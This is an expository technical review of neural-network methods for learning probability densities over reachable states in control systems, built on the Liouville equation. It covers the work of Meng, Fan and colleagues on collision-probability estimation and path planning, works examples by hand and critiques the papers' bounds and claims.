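# Learning the density of reachable states: the work of Chuchu Fan and Yue Meng

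## Why a density says more than a reachable set

Reachability analysis is a set of methods in control engineering for working out where a moving system, such as a robot, a car or an aircraft, could end up. An engineer starts with a set of possible initial states and a model of how the system moves, and computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. If the reachable set stays clear of every obstacle, a collision is impossible. Between 2021 and 2023, Yue Meng and Chuchu Fan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with several co-authors, trained neural networks to predict a density over the reachable set. With a density, one can also calculate how likely the system is to be in any part of the set. They used the resulting collision probabilities to plan paths.

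The motivating case is a robot that has to get past some obstacles when its sensors give only a rough estimate of its starting state. The controller steers it through safely from almost every possible start, but from a few it hits something. Worst-case reachability determines only whether the robot can reach an unsafe state. Here it can, so a planner that requires worst-case safety must reject the route. If every route has at least one unsafe start, the planner can only let the robot stop, as Meng, Qiu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States for Safe Autonomous Motion*. They call such a collision "inevitable in the worst case", which means that at least one possible start leads to a crash, even though the crash may be very rare.

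*Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2021) first presented the method, at the Conference on Robot Learning in London. Meng and Fan wrote it with Dawei Sun of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and two Ford employees, Zeng Qiu and Md Tawhid Bin Waez. Ford and NASA's University Leadership Initiative paid for the research. The 2022 paper, by the same group without Sun and with funding from Ford, applied the density to path planning for a simulated car and hovercraft. *Density Planner* (Lützow, Meng and colleagues, 2023) presented a different planner based on the density. Laura Lützow came from the Technical University of Munich on a German Academic Exchange Service fellowship, Andres Chavez Armijos of Boston University joined, and Ford again contributed. Fan summarised the 2021 and 2022 work in a talk, *Density of Reachable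 States for Safe Autonomous Motion Planning*, at a 2023 workshop on formal verification of machine learning.

### The case against worst-case analysis

Meng and colleagues object partly to the quality of existing tools. Computing a reachable set exactly is undecidable in general, and they note that this already holds for some systems whose dynamics are polynomials of degree above two. Practical tools for nonlinear systems therefore usually compute a larger set that contains the true one. They often use convex shapes and low-order approximations, and the excess can grow from one time step to the next. In the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, for example, states gather over time around a closed loop, and a convex shape that covers the loop must also cover its interior.

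Better tools would shrink that excess, but they wouldn't address the paper's other criticism, that a reachable set depends only on which starting states are possible and not on how probable they are. Two initial distributions with the same support (the set of states to which a distribution gives any probability) have the same reachable set at every later time, even if one of them puts nearly all its probability on harmless starting states.

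In the 2021 paper, Meng and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated ground robot and an obstacle in the middle of the map. They drew the robot's initial state from a truncated Gaussian distribution. As they narrowed its spread parameter σ from 1.0 to 0.02, their computed bounds on the collision probability fell from about 0.042 to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. They observe that worst-case analysis can only show that a collision is possible, not how far the risk has dropped.

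Worst-case analysis has an advantage that the papers pass over rather quickly. Its guarantee holds for any initial distribution, so nobody has to know that distribution. A collision probability is only as accurate as the initial distribution used to compute it. If an operator would not accept a failure at any probability, the right question is still whether it can happen. A density is most useful where some small risk is acceptable or unavoidable.

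### States, flow and density

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the dynamics, fixes its future. For the car in the 2022 paper it consists of two position coordinates and a heading angle. The dynamics are a rule

ẋ = f(x),

which gives the rate of change of every component of the state. A controller that chooses its commands from the current state becomes part of f, so the equation describes vehicle and controller together.

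The flow map Φ(x₀, t) is the state at time t of a system that started at x₀. Meng and colleagues assume that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that in any small region the velocities at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Each start then has exactly one trajectory, and two trajectories cannot meet at the same moment, so every state reached at time t traces back to a single x₀. If X₀ is the set of possible starts, the reachable set at time t is the set of all Φ(x₀, t) with x₀ in X₀.

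The integral of the state density ρ(x, t) over a region is the probability that the state lies in that region at time t. The density at a point is not a probability and can exceed one, but the integral over the whole state space must equal one.

The remaining ingredient is the divergence of the dynamics,

∇·f = ∂f₁/∂x₁ + … + ∂f_d/∂x_d,

where d is the number of state variables. It measures the rate at which the motion locally spreads neighbouring states apart (positive) or squeezes them together (negative). With the constants in the 2021 paper the Van der Pol system is ẋ = y, ẏ = (1 − x²)y − x, and its divergence is 1 − x². A small cloud of states therefore expands in area while it is in the strip where x lies between −1 and 1, and contracts outside it.

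### The Liouville equation

Imagine releasing a vast number of copies of the robot, scattered over the possible starts according to the initial density ρ₀. Each copy follows the dynamics, and no copy appears or disappears along the way. The number of copies in any small box of state space can then change only because some cross its faces. Written for the density, that bookkeeping is the Liouville equation:

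∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρf) = 0.

The Liouville equation has the same form as conservation of mass in a fluid, with probability in place of mass. Ehrendorfer, in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*, derives it by following a region that moves with the flow. The probability inside the region must stay constant because no trajectory crosses its boundary. Ehrendorfer was writing about weather forecasting, where the problem is much the same because forecasters also run a known model from an uncertain starting point.

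Solving the equation everywhere at once is hard. It is a partial differential equation in d dimensions plus time, and as Nakamura-Zimmerer, Venturi and colleagues (2019), in *Density Propagation with Characteristics-based Deep Learning*, explain, the region that holds the probability can twist into such thin curves that a direct solution needs an extremely fine grid. Following the density along one trajectory is far easier. The product rule splits the second term of the Liouville equation into f·∇ρ + ρ(∇·f). Along a trajectory the state moves with velocity f, so the chain rule gives

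dρ/dt = ∂ρ/∂t + f·∇ρ = −(∇·f)ρ.

This is an ordinary differential equation for a single number, and its solution is an exponential:

ρ(Φ(x₀, t), t) = ρ₀(x₀) · G(x₀, t), with G(x₀, t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ ∇·f(Φ(x₀, τ)) dτ).

Meng and colleagues call G the density concentration function. It is the factor by which the density around a trajectory has grown or shrunk since time 0. Geometrically, G is the reciprocal of the factor by which a tiny volume of states around x₀ changes size as it moves, an interpretation that goes back to a result the mathematician Joseph Liouville published in 1838. If the flow halves the volume, the same probability sits in half the space, so the density doubles.

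The formula is the product of G, which depends on the dynamics and the starting point, and ρ₀, which alone describes which starting points are likely. Someone who has G and the flow map Φ can therefore find the density for a new initial distribution by multiplying G by the new ρ₀. This is why the authors train their neural network to approximate only G and Φ.

The formula predates the 2021 paper. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues had already used it to train a network to learn the density for one fixed initial distribution. Haddad, Halder and Singh had applied it to vehicles in *Density-based Stochastic Reachability Computation for Occupancy Prediction in Automated Driving* (2020). They drew random starting states, integrated the state and its density together along each trajectory, and proposed using the resulting weighted points to compute collision probabilities while driving. The 2021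 paper's claim to be "the first to provide an explicit probability density function" for the reachable states of such systems is therefore too broad. Its narrower claim to be first with a learned method that handles a new initial distribution without retraining is more consistent with the earlier work.

The introduction to the 2021 paper also contains a slip that could confuse a reader. It describes Liouville's theorem as asserting that the density is constant along trajectories. That is the version for Hamiltonian systems, such as a frictionless pendulum, where the divergence is zero. In general the density along a trajectory changes at the rate −(∇·f)ρ, and the paper's own equations are correct on this point. One of its ten test systems does have the constant-density property. The Kraichnan–Orszag system,

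ẋ₁ = x₁x₃, ẋ₂ = −x₂x₃, ẋ₃ = −x₁² + x₂²,

has divergence x₃ − x₃ + 0 = 0, so G equals 1 everywhere. For most of the other systems a constant density would defeat the purpose, since the authors want to find the places where controllers make states bunch together.

### A system small enough to solve by hand

An appendix to the 2021 paper uses a one-dimensional system whose density has an exact formula, and Ehrendorfer works through the same equation. It is

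ẋ = −x², with x₀ somewhere between 0 and 1.

Every point drifts towards zero, and points further out drift faster, so the gaps between points shrink. The flow map is Φ(x₀, t) = x₀/(1 + t·x₀), and the divergence is −2x. Integrating the divergence along the trajectory gives G(x₀, t) = (1 + t·x₀)².

At t = 1, the trajectory from x₀ = 0 is still at 0 and the one from x₀ = 1 has reached 0.5, so the reachable set is exactly [0, 0.5]. G is now (1 + x₀)², which ranges from 1 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 0.5. If x₀ is uniform on [0, 1], then ρ₀ = 1 and the density at time 1 equals G, which is 1/(1 − x)² in terms of the current position x.

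Suppose an obstacle occupies the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5, the top fifth of the reachable set. The risk of hitting it is the integral of the density 1/(1 − x)² over that stretch, which is 2 − 5/3, or one third. Running the system backwards gives the same answer, because the states in [0.4, 0.5] started in [2/3, 1], which is a third of the initial interval. Someone who knew only the reachable set and assumed that its points were equally likely would put the risk at one fifth.

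Now let the initial density be 2(1 − x₀), which favours starts near zero. The possible starts are the same, so the reachable set is still [0, 0.5], and G has not changed either. The density at time 1 has:

| Start x₀ | Position at t = 1 | G | Density, uniform start | Density, start 2(1 − x₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The probability of being in the top fifth falls from one third to one ninth. With the more lopsided initial density 10(1 − x₀)⁹, it falls further to (1/3)¹⁰, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the reachable set is still [0, 0.5]. Under worst-case analysis, hitting the obstacle is possible in all three cases. The robot's situation is similar to the last case.

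### What the equation assumes

The derivation requires deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same start always leads to the same future, so all the randomness is in the initial state. The initial distribution must be known and have bounded support, so a Gaussian must have its tails cut off. The distribution can otherwise have any shape. Lützow and colleagues describe it as "arbitrary but known", but it is hard to know for a real vehicle. Haddad and colleagues suggest taking it from a particle filter or an extended Kalman filter, algorithms that combine sensor readings into a running estimate of the state. If that estimate is overconfident, the collision probability will be wrong even if G is accurate. In the example, the change from one third to one ninth came entirely from changing ρ₀.

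Uncertainty about the system itself can enter in one way, through an unknown quantity that stays fixed during the run. This quantity becomes an extra state variable with time derivative zero, and its uncertainty becomes part of the initial distribution. In the 2021 paper's inverted pendulum, two of the four state variables are coefficients of the controller. Lützow and colleagues treat a constant bias in a car's heading sensor the same way.

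Such a variable never changes, but it can alter the density a great deal. The 2021 paper includes a car that tracks a fixed reference point, with an unknown error a between 0 and 1 in its dynamics. With the paper's constants, the divergence at zero tracking error is 2a − 1.5, so nearby states there squeeze together when a is below 0.75 and spread apart when it is above. The drawback is that each unknown quantity adds a dimension.

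A disturbance that varies at random during the motion does not fit this scheme. A steady crosswind of unknown strength can be an extra state, but gusts cannot, because two runs from an identical start would then end in different places and there would be no single flow map. Palmer (2003), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, draws the same line for weather models: the Liouville equation covers uncertainty in the starting conditions, and adding uncertainty in the model leads to a form of the Fokker–Planck equation. In its simplest version, with noise of equal strength in every direction, that equation is

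∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρf) = D∇²ρ,

where D sets the strength of the noise. The new term spreads probability from each point to its neighbours. The density at a point then depends on what the density around it is doing, so one can no longer compute it by following a single trajectory, and the product ρ₀ · G no longer gives the answer.

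## How the network learns motion and density together

Integrating two equations along a trajectory gives the flow map Φ and the concentration function G for only one starting state. Because the set of possible starting states is infinite, Meng and colleagues train a neural network to approximate both functions across the whole set.

### Inputs, outputs and loss

The network takes a starting state x₀ and a time t. It returns a prediction of the state at time t, plus one extra number z, from which

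G(x₀, t) = exp(t · z(x₀, t)).

The exponential keeps G positive, and the factor t makes G equal 1 at time 0, when the density has not yet changed. The exact formula for G implies that the correct z is minus the average divergence along the trajectory up to time t. This average can stay moderate even when the density grows exponentially. The predicted state has no such built-in constraint, so the network has to learn from data that Φ(x₀, 0) = x₀.

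The training data are simulated trajectories. Each one consists of the states x_k at times kΔt, and the authors also compute the divergence at every x_k. Training minimises

L = λ Σ [Φ(x₀, kΔt) − x_k]² + Σ [Ġ(x₀, kΔt) + G(x₀, kΔt) · ∇·f(x_k)]²,

where Φ and G now stand for the network's approximations, the sums run over all trajectories and time steps, and λ sets the balance between the two errors. The λ term is the squared error in the predicted state. The other term measures how far G departs from dG/dt = −(∇·f)G, which is the Liouville equation along a trajectory. The divergence in it comes from the simulated state, so a wrong predicted position does not corrupt the target for G.

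The method approximates the time derivative Ġ with a finite difference, [G(x₀, (k+1)Δt) − G(x₀, kΔt)]/Δt. A network that satisfied this version perfectly would reproduce Euler's method, the simplest scheme for integrating a differential equation, including its error. In the Van der Pol system at x = 2.5, the divergence is −5.25. Over one step of 0.05 s, Euler's method multiplies G by 1.26, while an exponential with the same divergence multiplies it by 1.30. The gap is much smaller where the divergence is closer to zero, but it grows with the square of the step, and one of the test systems has a step of one second. Automatic differentiation, which gives exact derivatives of a network's output, would avoid the problem. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues had used it for their Liouville term in 2019.

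For most of the test systems the authors have a formula for the divergence, and where the controller is itself a neural network they can differentiate it automatically. Their F-16 simulator has no such formula. There they nudge each state variable up and down by ε = 10⁻⁸ and take

∂f_i/∂x_i ≈ [f_i(x + ε in variable i) − f_i(x − ε in variable i)] / 2ε.

This takes two evaluations of f per variable, or 26 for the aircraft's 13 variables. The system is therefore a "black box" only in the sense that its equations can be unknown. The method still requires a simulator that can be set to any chosen state and return the rates of change, so recorded flights alone would not be enough. The F-16's controller switches between modes. If its commands jump at a switch, f is not Lipschitz there and the formula for G does not cover the jump.

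### No density labels, and no fixed initial distribution

The loss contains no density values. G starts at 1 and the divergence sets its rate of change, so these two determine G at every later time. The paper calls this semi-supervised learning because the network learns motion from simulated states and density from an equation.

The saving is smaller than it sounds because labels are easy to compute in this problem. The authors already have the divergence at every step. Summing those values along a trajectory, multiplying by Δt and changing the sign gives an estimate of ln G, which they could have trained on directly.

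Learning G instead of ρ matters more, because G does not depend on the initial density ρ₀. The 2019 network of Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues takes a current state x and a time and returns the log density for one particular ρ₀. They trained it on density values along simulated trajectories, with a penalty for violating the Liouville equation at those and other points. A different ρ₀ would change all of those density values, so they would have to retrain the network, while a user of the 2021 network only has to multiply G by the new ρ₀.

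The older design has the advantage of returning the density at any state the user chooses. The 2021 network works forward from x₀, so the user must first find the initial state that leads to the chosen one. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues had considered learning the flow map but thought it might be harder than solving the Liouville equation itself.

They also had trouble with fast-growing densities. In their test of a satellite controller with seven variables, the density grew almost exponentially, and a network trained on the whole time span at once was quite inaccurate, so they had to lengthen the span in four stages. They concluded that the method suits densities that have a complicated shape but don't vary too drastically in magnitude. The form exp(t·z), which Meng and colleagues chose for numerical stability, is a sensible response to such growth.

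The 2021 claim to handle "arbitrary" initial distributions holds only for distributions whose support is bounded and lies inside the region from which the training data's initial states were drawn. For the ground robot, that region has initial speeds between 1.0 and 1.5. In a later timing test on the same robot, Meng and colleagues list initial speeds from 0 to 1, so either one of the ranges is a misprint or the network was extrapolating.

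### The ten test systems

| System | State variables | Controller | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | none | 50 steps of 0.05 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | neural network | 10 steps of 1 s |
| Kraichnan–Orszag system | 3 | none | 80 steps of 0.125 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | linear-quadratic regulator | 50 steps of 0.02 s |
| Ground robot | 4 | neural network | 50 steps of 0.05 s |
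| Car tracking a fixed point | 5 | tracking controller | 50 steps of 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | neural network | 12 steps of 0.1 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | neural network | 50 steps of 0.1 s |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 13 | hybrid | 106 steps of 0.033 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | neural network | 50 steps of 0.15 s |

The dimensions are the ones the paper reports, although its equations for the tracking car contain only four variables. The larger systems start from fairly small sets. In the platoon, no state variable has an initial range wider than 0.2.

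Each system's dataset contains 10,000 simulated trajectories, 80% for training and the rest for validation. Every network has three hidden layers of 64 units with ReLU activations, or roughly 9,000 to 11,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training took one to two hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

### Density accuracy

To test the network's density estimates, the authors integrated the state and density equations along 20,000 to 100,000 trajectories per system and treated the results as the true density. They then used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, to compare this density with the estimates from their network and from three methods that use only sampled states. A histogram counts the samples in each box of a grid. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every sample and sums them. The third method fits a Gaussian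 process, a smooth random function, to the samples.

The network had the lowest KL divergence throughout. The histogram gave no usable estimate for the three systems with seven or more variables, since even ten intervals per variable would make ten million boxes in seven dimensions. On those three systems, the network's KL divergence was 30.13% to 99.87% lower than that of kernel density estimation.

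The paper is inconsistent about its best result. In the introduction, Meng and colleagues give a reduction of up to 99.89% compared with sampling-based methods. In the results section, they give the largest reduction as 99.69%, against the histogram on the Kraichnan–Orszag system, but a few lines later they report 99.87% against kernel density estimation. They round the claim to 99% on their project page. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion, but no experiment in the results section matches the 99.89% figure.

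A more important limitation is that the 99.69% figure comes from the Kraichnan–Orszag system, which has zero divergence. An untrained program that always returned G = 1 would have the right density along every trajectory, while the histogram has to reconstruct a three-dimensional density from counts. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how well the network learns a density that changes.

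The baselines are also at a disadvantage on the other systems. They use only the samples' final positions, while the network's density estimate uses the exact ρ₀ and was trained with the divergence of the dynamics. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the Liouville equation is worth using. The natural competitor would be integrating that equation along each trajectory, but this method supplied the ground truth, so its error here is zero by definition. The network approximates a calculation that one can already do well, so the case for it has to rest on fast evaluation and on its ReLU structure, which the RPM algorithm needs to turn densities into probabilities.

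In an appendix experiment on ẋ = −x², Meng and colleagues compared a Liouville-based density estimate from 10,000 samples with histograms built from 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. The Liouville estimate had the lowest KL divergence from the exact density, with a hundredth of the largest histogram's data. Each sample in a histogram adds one to a count, whereas each trajectory in the Liouville estimate carries its own density value, so only the values between trajectories have to be estimated. Meng and colleagues describe doing this by nearest-neighbour interpolation and do not mention a network, so the experiment supports using the Liouville equation but does not test the network.

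### What the generalisation bound covers

The authors also offer a theoretical guarantee, adapted from statistical learning theory. Take one trajectory and add up the network's squared errors over all its time steps, both in the state and in the Liouville equation. Call the trajectory bad if the total exceeds a chosen tolerance γ. The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that a newly drawn trajectory is bad. The limit falls as the number of training trajectories grows, and it is looser for a smaller γ or a more flexible class of networks. (The printed inequality takes the probability of an expectation, which is a fixed number. It makes sense only if one reads it as a statement about individual trajectories.)

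The theorem assumes that the training trajectories and the new trajectory are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the error on a trajectory cannot exceed some fixed value. It also assumes that training has found a network that fits every training equation exactly, whereas real training leaves some error. The theorem uses the true time derivative of G, but the training code uses the finite difference. Because the inequality contains an unspecified constant, it gives a trend but not a numerical bound. The paper supports this trend with a test on the Van der Pol system, where the error on held-out data fell as the training set grew to 80,000 samples.

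Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem limits only how often the error is large, so predictions from a small cluster of starting states can still be badly wrong. This becomes a practical problem when the user changes the initial distribution ρ₀. If 1% of uniformly drawn starting states give bad trajectories, a new distribution whose density reaches twenty times the uniform density could put up to 20% of its probability on those states. The guarantee is weakest for narrow initial distributions, which are also where the method could improve most on worst-case analysis.

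### Newer density solvers

Several groups published related solvers in 2026. Their designs can be compared with the 2021 work, but their accuracy figures cannot be compared directly because the groups used different test systems and baselines.

Campos Pinto, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *A neural characteristic mapping method*, also learn a flow map, for problems in plasma and fluid physics. Their map runs backwards, from a current state to its origin, so it gives the density at any chosen point. They do not need a separate output for density, because the volume change that determines G can be computed from the map's derivatives. Computing the density this way conserves total probability exactly if the learned map is one-to-one, even if the map is inaccurate. The 2021 loss does not force z to agree with the predicted motion in this way. A separate output is still reasonable for a ReLU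 network, because the network's derivatives are constant on each piece, and a density computed from them would jump at the boundaries.

Campos Pinto and colleagues also explain that a single network works poorly over long times because the flow stretches and folds the state space, making the map steadily harder to represent. They train one network per short interval and chain the networks together, while the 2021 method uses one network for the whole run. However, Campos Pinto and colleagues tested only flows with zero divergence and set the volume factor to one, so they have not yet shown that their approach works when the density along a trajectory changes.

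For systems with continuous random noise, the nearest counterpart to learning G is the method Zeng, Wan and colleagues (2026) present in *A transition-density-based operator learning method for Fokker-Planck equations*. Their network learns the density of the state at time t given that the system started at x₀. To handle a new ρ₀, they average this density over starting states weighted by ρ₀, without retraining. The averaging takes 10,000 or more random samples in their experiments, whereas the 2021 method needs one multiplication. They tested their method in two and four dimensions, and they still describe a shortage of methods that handle many initial conditions efficiently. Their method requires noise in every direction, so it does not replace the 2021 network for deterministic systems.

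The newer work gives clearly stronger guarantees. In *Physics-informed Learning for Orbital Uncertainty Propagation with Error Bounds*, Kong, Lahijanian and McMahon (2026) train one network to approximate the density of a satellite's state and another to approximate the first network's error. From the second network they derive an error bound that applies to every state in a chosen domain at a given time. They then use this bound to calculate upper and lower limits on the probability of an event such as a conjunction. The 2021 theorem cannot provide such limits, although they depend on the error network having learned the error well enough. The newer method is less flexible, however. Kong and colleagues train for one given initial distribution, and their orbital tests have four to six variables.

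A safety calculation also needs more than a good density. Amorese and Lahijanian (2026) point out in *Learning Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems for Formal Uncertainty Propagation and Probabilistic Evaluation* that a neural network density generally has no integral that one can write down, and that simple random simulation becomes inaccurate for events with probabilities around one in a million or less. They avoid the integral by learning the dynamics in a form that lets them directly bound the probability of ending up in a box-shaped region. The bound holds for the learned dynamics and applies to the real system only as far as the learned model matches it.

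## From density to the probability of an unsafe state

For one starting state, the trained network predicts where the system will be and by what factor the density there has changed. A collision probability has to account for every possible starting state, and there are infinitely many. Meng and colleagues reduce the calculation to a finite sum using Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), an algorithm that splits a ReLU network into pieces simple enough to handle exactly.

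### Cutting the network into affine pieces

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed set of positive neurons, each neuron outputs either this sum or zero, so the whole network is one affine function, y = Cx + d. The inputs that share a pattern of positive neurons form a polyhedron, because each neuron contributes one linear inequality. These polyhedra, or cells, tile the input space.

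RPM starts in one cell and finds which of the cell's inequalities form its faces by solving linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Crossing a face switches certain neurons on or off, and from those switches RPM computes the inequalities and the affine function of the next cell. It continues from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the chosen set of inputs. Vincent and Schwager first published the procedure in 2020 and proved it correct in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022).

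Other exact tools work through a network layer by layer and give no result until they finish, but RPM can stop at the first unsafe cell. On two aircraft collision-avoidance networks that violated a safety property, RPM found the violation in 0.01 s, while the fastest exact competitor took five to seven seconds. On two networks that satisfied the property, RPM was slower than that competitor. Calculating a probability is more like this second case, because it requires finding every cell that leads to the unsafe region.

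The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of cells. A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, but according to Vincent and Schwager the number that occur is closer to Nⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. The density network has 192 hidden neurons. With the time fixed, that rule gives about 37,000 cells for two state variables and 1.4 billion for four, although a small set of starting states would overlap far fewer of them.

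### The forward calculation

Meng and colleagues fix the time t before they run RPM, so each time step has its own list of cells. On each cell, the network sends a starting state x₀ to a pair (z, x) by an affine function, where x is the predicted state and exp(t·z) is the predicted value of G. The unsafe region must also be a polyhedron. For an obstacle, it contains every state whose position lies inside the obstacle, whatever the heading and speed. The appendix to the paper then gives these steps for each cell:

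1. Intersect the cell's image at time t with the unsafe region.
2. Solve two linear programs to find the smallest and largest z on that intersection.
3. Multiply exp(t·z_min) and exp(t·z_max) by ρ₀(x̃), the initial density at the centre x̃ of the starting cell.
4. Multiply both results by V, the volume of the intersection in state space.

Adding up the results over all cells gives

P_min = Σ ρ₀(x̃ₖ) · exp(t·z_k,min) · Vₖ,

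and the same sum with z_k,max gives P_max. Neither the obstacle nor ρ₀ affects the cells, so a user can change both without running RPM again.

The paper's main text instead multiplies the density by the volume of the starting cell. That must be a slip, because the formula uses the density at time t, when the states occupy a different volume.

### The backward route

One can also run the calculation in reverse. For each cell, Meng and colleagues take the part of the image that lies in the unsafe region and map it back through the affine function to get the set of starting states in that cell that end up unsafe. The probability of this set is the integral of ρ₀ over it, which they approximate by the set's volume times ρ₀ at its centre.

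The backward route computes a collision probability from only the flow map and ρ₀, without G, because the probability of being in a region at time t equals the probability of having started at a state that leads there. The learned density is therefore optional for the safety question that motivates the paper, though it is useful for other questions, such as where states concentrate or whether the system enters a region at high density.

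Working backwards also makes it easier to find the probability of a collision over a whole run. Each forward probability is for a single instant, and the chance of a collision at some point in the run can be anywhere between the largest of these probabilities and their sum. Working backwards, one could merge the unsafe starting sets from all time steps, so that a start that leads to a collision at several steps is counted once.

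### Are the bounds really bounds?

Meng and colleagues call P_min and P_max lower and upper bounds. We can check this by hand for the system ẋ = −x² from the opening section. At t = 1, states that started in [2/3, 1] are in the obstacle's stretch [0.4, 0.5]. Suppose the network has a single cell there, with the correct positions and the correct G at both ends. G then ranges from 2.78 to 4, the final volume is 0.1, and the centre of the starting cell is 5/6.

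| Initial density ρ₀ | Calculated range | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.278 to 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 2(1 − x₀) | 0.093 to 0.133 | 0.111 |
| 3(1 − x₀)² | 0.023 to 0.033 | 0.037 |
| 10(1 − x₀)⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

(The formula in the main text would give 0.93 to 1.33 for the uniform start.)

In the last two rows the true probability exceeds the upper "bound", by a factor of more than 40 in the final row. The linear programs account for the variation of z across the cell, but the method evaluates ρ₀ only at the centre. When ρ₀ curves upwards, as it does in these two rows, its average over the cell is higher than its value at the centre, so the calculation underestimates the risk. The tail of a Gaussian also curves upwards, and rare collisions often come from the tail.

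Smaller cells reduce the error. Splitting the starting cell in half gives a range of 0.032 to 0.038 for 3(1 − x₀)², which contains the true value. For 10(1 − x₀)⁹, two cells still give an upper figure of only 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the true value. The authors acknowledge the approximation and correctly remark that it becomes accurate as the partition gets finer, but this does not make it a bound at any particular cell size. Replacing ρ₀(x̃) with the smallest and largest values of ρ₀ on the cell would give lower and upper bounds. With one cell and 3(1 − x₀)², these would be 0 and 0.133, which are valid but not very informative.

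These calculations assume that the network is exact at the cell's ends. A trained network has errors in both z and the predicted state, and P_min and P_max don't account for either. The two predictions can also be inconsistent with each other. In the example, the affine map shrinks the cell from a length of 1/3 to 0.1, so G would have to be 3.33 throughout the cell to conserve probability, but the network predicts density separately and can give other values. The forward probabilities of all the cells may therefore not add up to one, and the forward and backward routes may give different answers. Comparing the two routes would detect some of these errors with little computation, but not errors in the flow map, which both routes share.

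### The ground robot

The main test of this calculation is the ground-robot experiment from the opening section. The collision probability fell from about 0.042 to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ as Meng and colleagues narrowed the Gaussian spread σ from 1.0 to 0.02. The robot's state variables are two position coordinates, heading and speed.

A large fall is plausible, because a narrow distribution around a safe start puts little probability on starts that lead to a collision. The value at the lower end is much less certain. With σ at 0.02, a cell 0.1 wide spans five standard deviations, and the Gaussian density can change by several orders of magnitude across it, so an error like the one in the last row of the table is quite possible. A slight error in the predicted path could also change whether a group of starts is predicted to hit the obstacle.

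The paper reports no simulated collision rate to compare with these figures. At a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, a collision would occur about once in 280,000 runs, so observing a hundred would take roughly 28 million runs, which is still feasible for such a simple simulator. At σ = 1.0, a few thousand runs would have been enough.

The calculation is meant to run while the robot drives, and checking polyhedra for overlap takes most of the computation. To save time, the method first encloses each polyhedron in a box. If two boxes don't overlap, the polyhedra inside them can't either, and comparing boxes is much quicker. On a 12-core processor, this cut the time for 50 time steps from about 3.1 s to 0.8 s. That is 0.016 s per step, which is shorter than the robot's time step of 0.05 s.

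This timing, however, is for a test that only checks whether the robot can enter a square unsafe region at low, medium or high density. It could at low and medium density, but not at high density. A full probability calculation also requires the volume of every intersection. The density bands are a poor guide to risk. The "low" band extends up to a density of e², about 7.4, but a uniform distribution over the test's starting set has a density of only about 1.8. Most of the probability could therefore cross the unsafe region in the "low" band.

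### How concentrated the states are

If most of the probability is concentrated in a small part of the reachable set, a planner that treats the whole set as equally dangerous gives up a lot of free space. Meng and colleagues measured this concentration for the ground robot one second into its run, using three truncated Gaussian initial distributions. They removed the cells with the lowest density and recorded how much volume and probability remained.

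| Mean initial heading | Variance of each variable | Share of reachable volume kept | Probability in it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 3% | 89.8% |
| 1.3 | 0.02 | 11% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 77% | 55.1% |

For the first starting distribution, a map of the dense region would be far more useful than the full reachable set. Changing only the mean heading moves the dense region to a different part of the map and makes it several times larger. With the wider starting distribution in the last row, the concentration almost disappears. The concentration therefore depends at least as much on ρ₀ as on the robot and its controller.

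The 55.1% in the last row is also odd. The densest 77% of a set must hold at least 77% of the probability, because everything left out is less dense than everything kept. The reported figure is a lower limit, so it may be very loose. Another possible explanation is that the volumes are areas on the two-dimensional map, while the densities refer to all four state variables. In either case, the figure is not a reliable estimate of how much probability the region holds.

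### Comparison with worst-case tools

On the Van der Pol oscillator, Meng and colleagues compared their sets with those from two worst-case tools, DryVR and GSG. They divided the volume of each set by that of the convex hull of the simulated states, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Over the run, this ratio grew from 1.97 to 5.30 for DryVR and from 1.76 to 2.81 for GSG. RPM's cells showed most of the density around the closed loop and little in the interior.

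The volumes show that the two tools overestimate a lot on this system, but not that the learned set is better, because the tools have a different task. Fan had developed DryVR with colleagues at the University of Illinois. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) describes how the tool simulates several trajectories and learns from them a limit on how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. It then uses that limit to widen each trajectory so that it covers the starting states in between. The resulting set contains every reachable state if the learned limit is correct, which it is with high probability.

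*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) explains how GSG computes a set guaranteed to contain every output of a neural network for a given set of inputs. GSG splits the input set into boxes and computes an outer bound on the network's outputs for each one. It then keeps splitting whichever box has a bound that extends furthest beyond a set of sampled outputs. The guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the network matches it.

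RPM's set is likewise exact for the learned network and has no guarantee for the oscillator. Comparing volumes can't show whether it is smaller than DryVR's set because it is more accurate or because the network has missed some reachable states. Using the convex hull as the yardstick also affects the comparison, because a tool that returns a convex set can't score below 1 unless it leaves out some of the simulated states, whereas RPM's union of cells can follow the loop. A fairer test would also report how many new simulated states fall outside each set.

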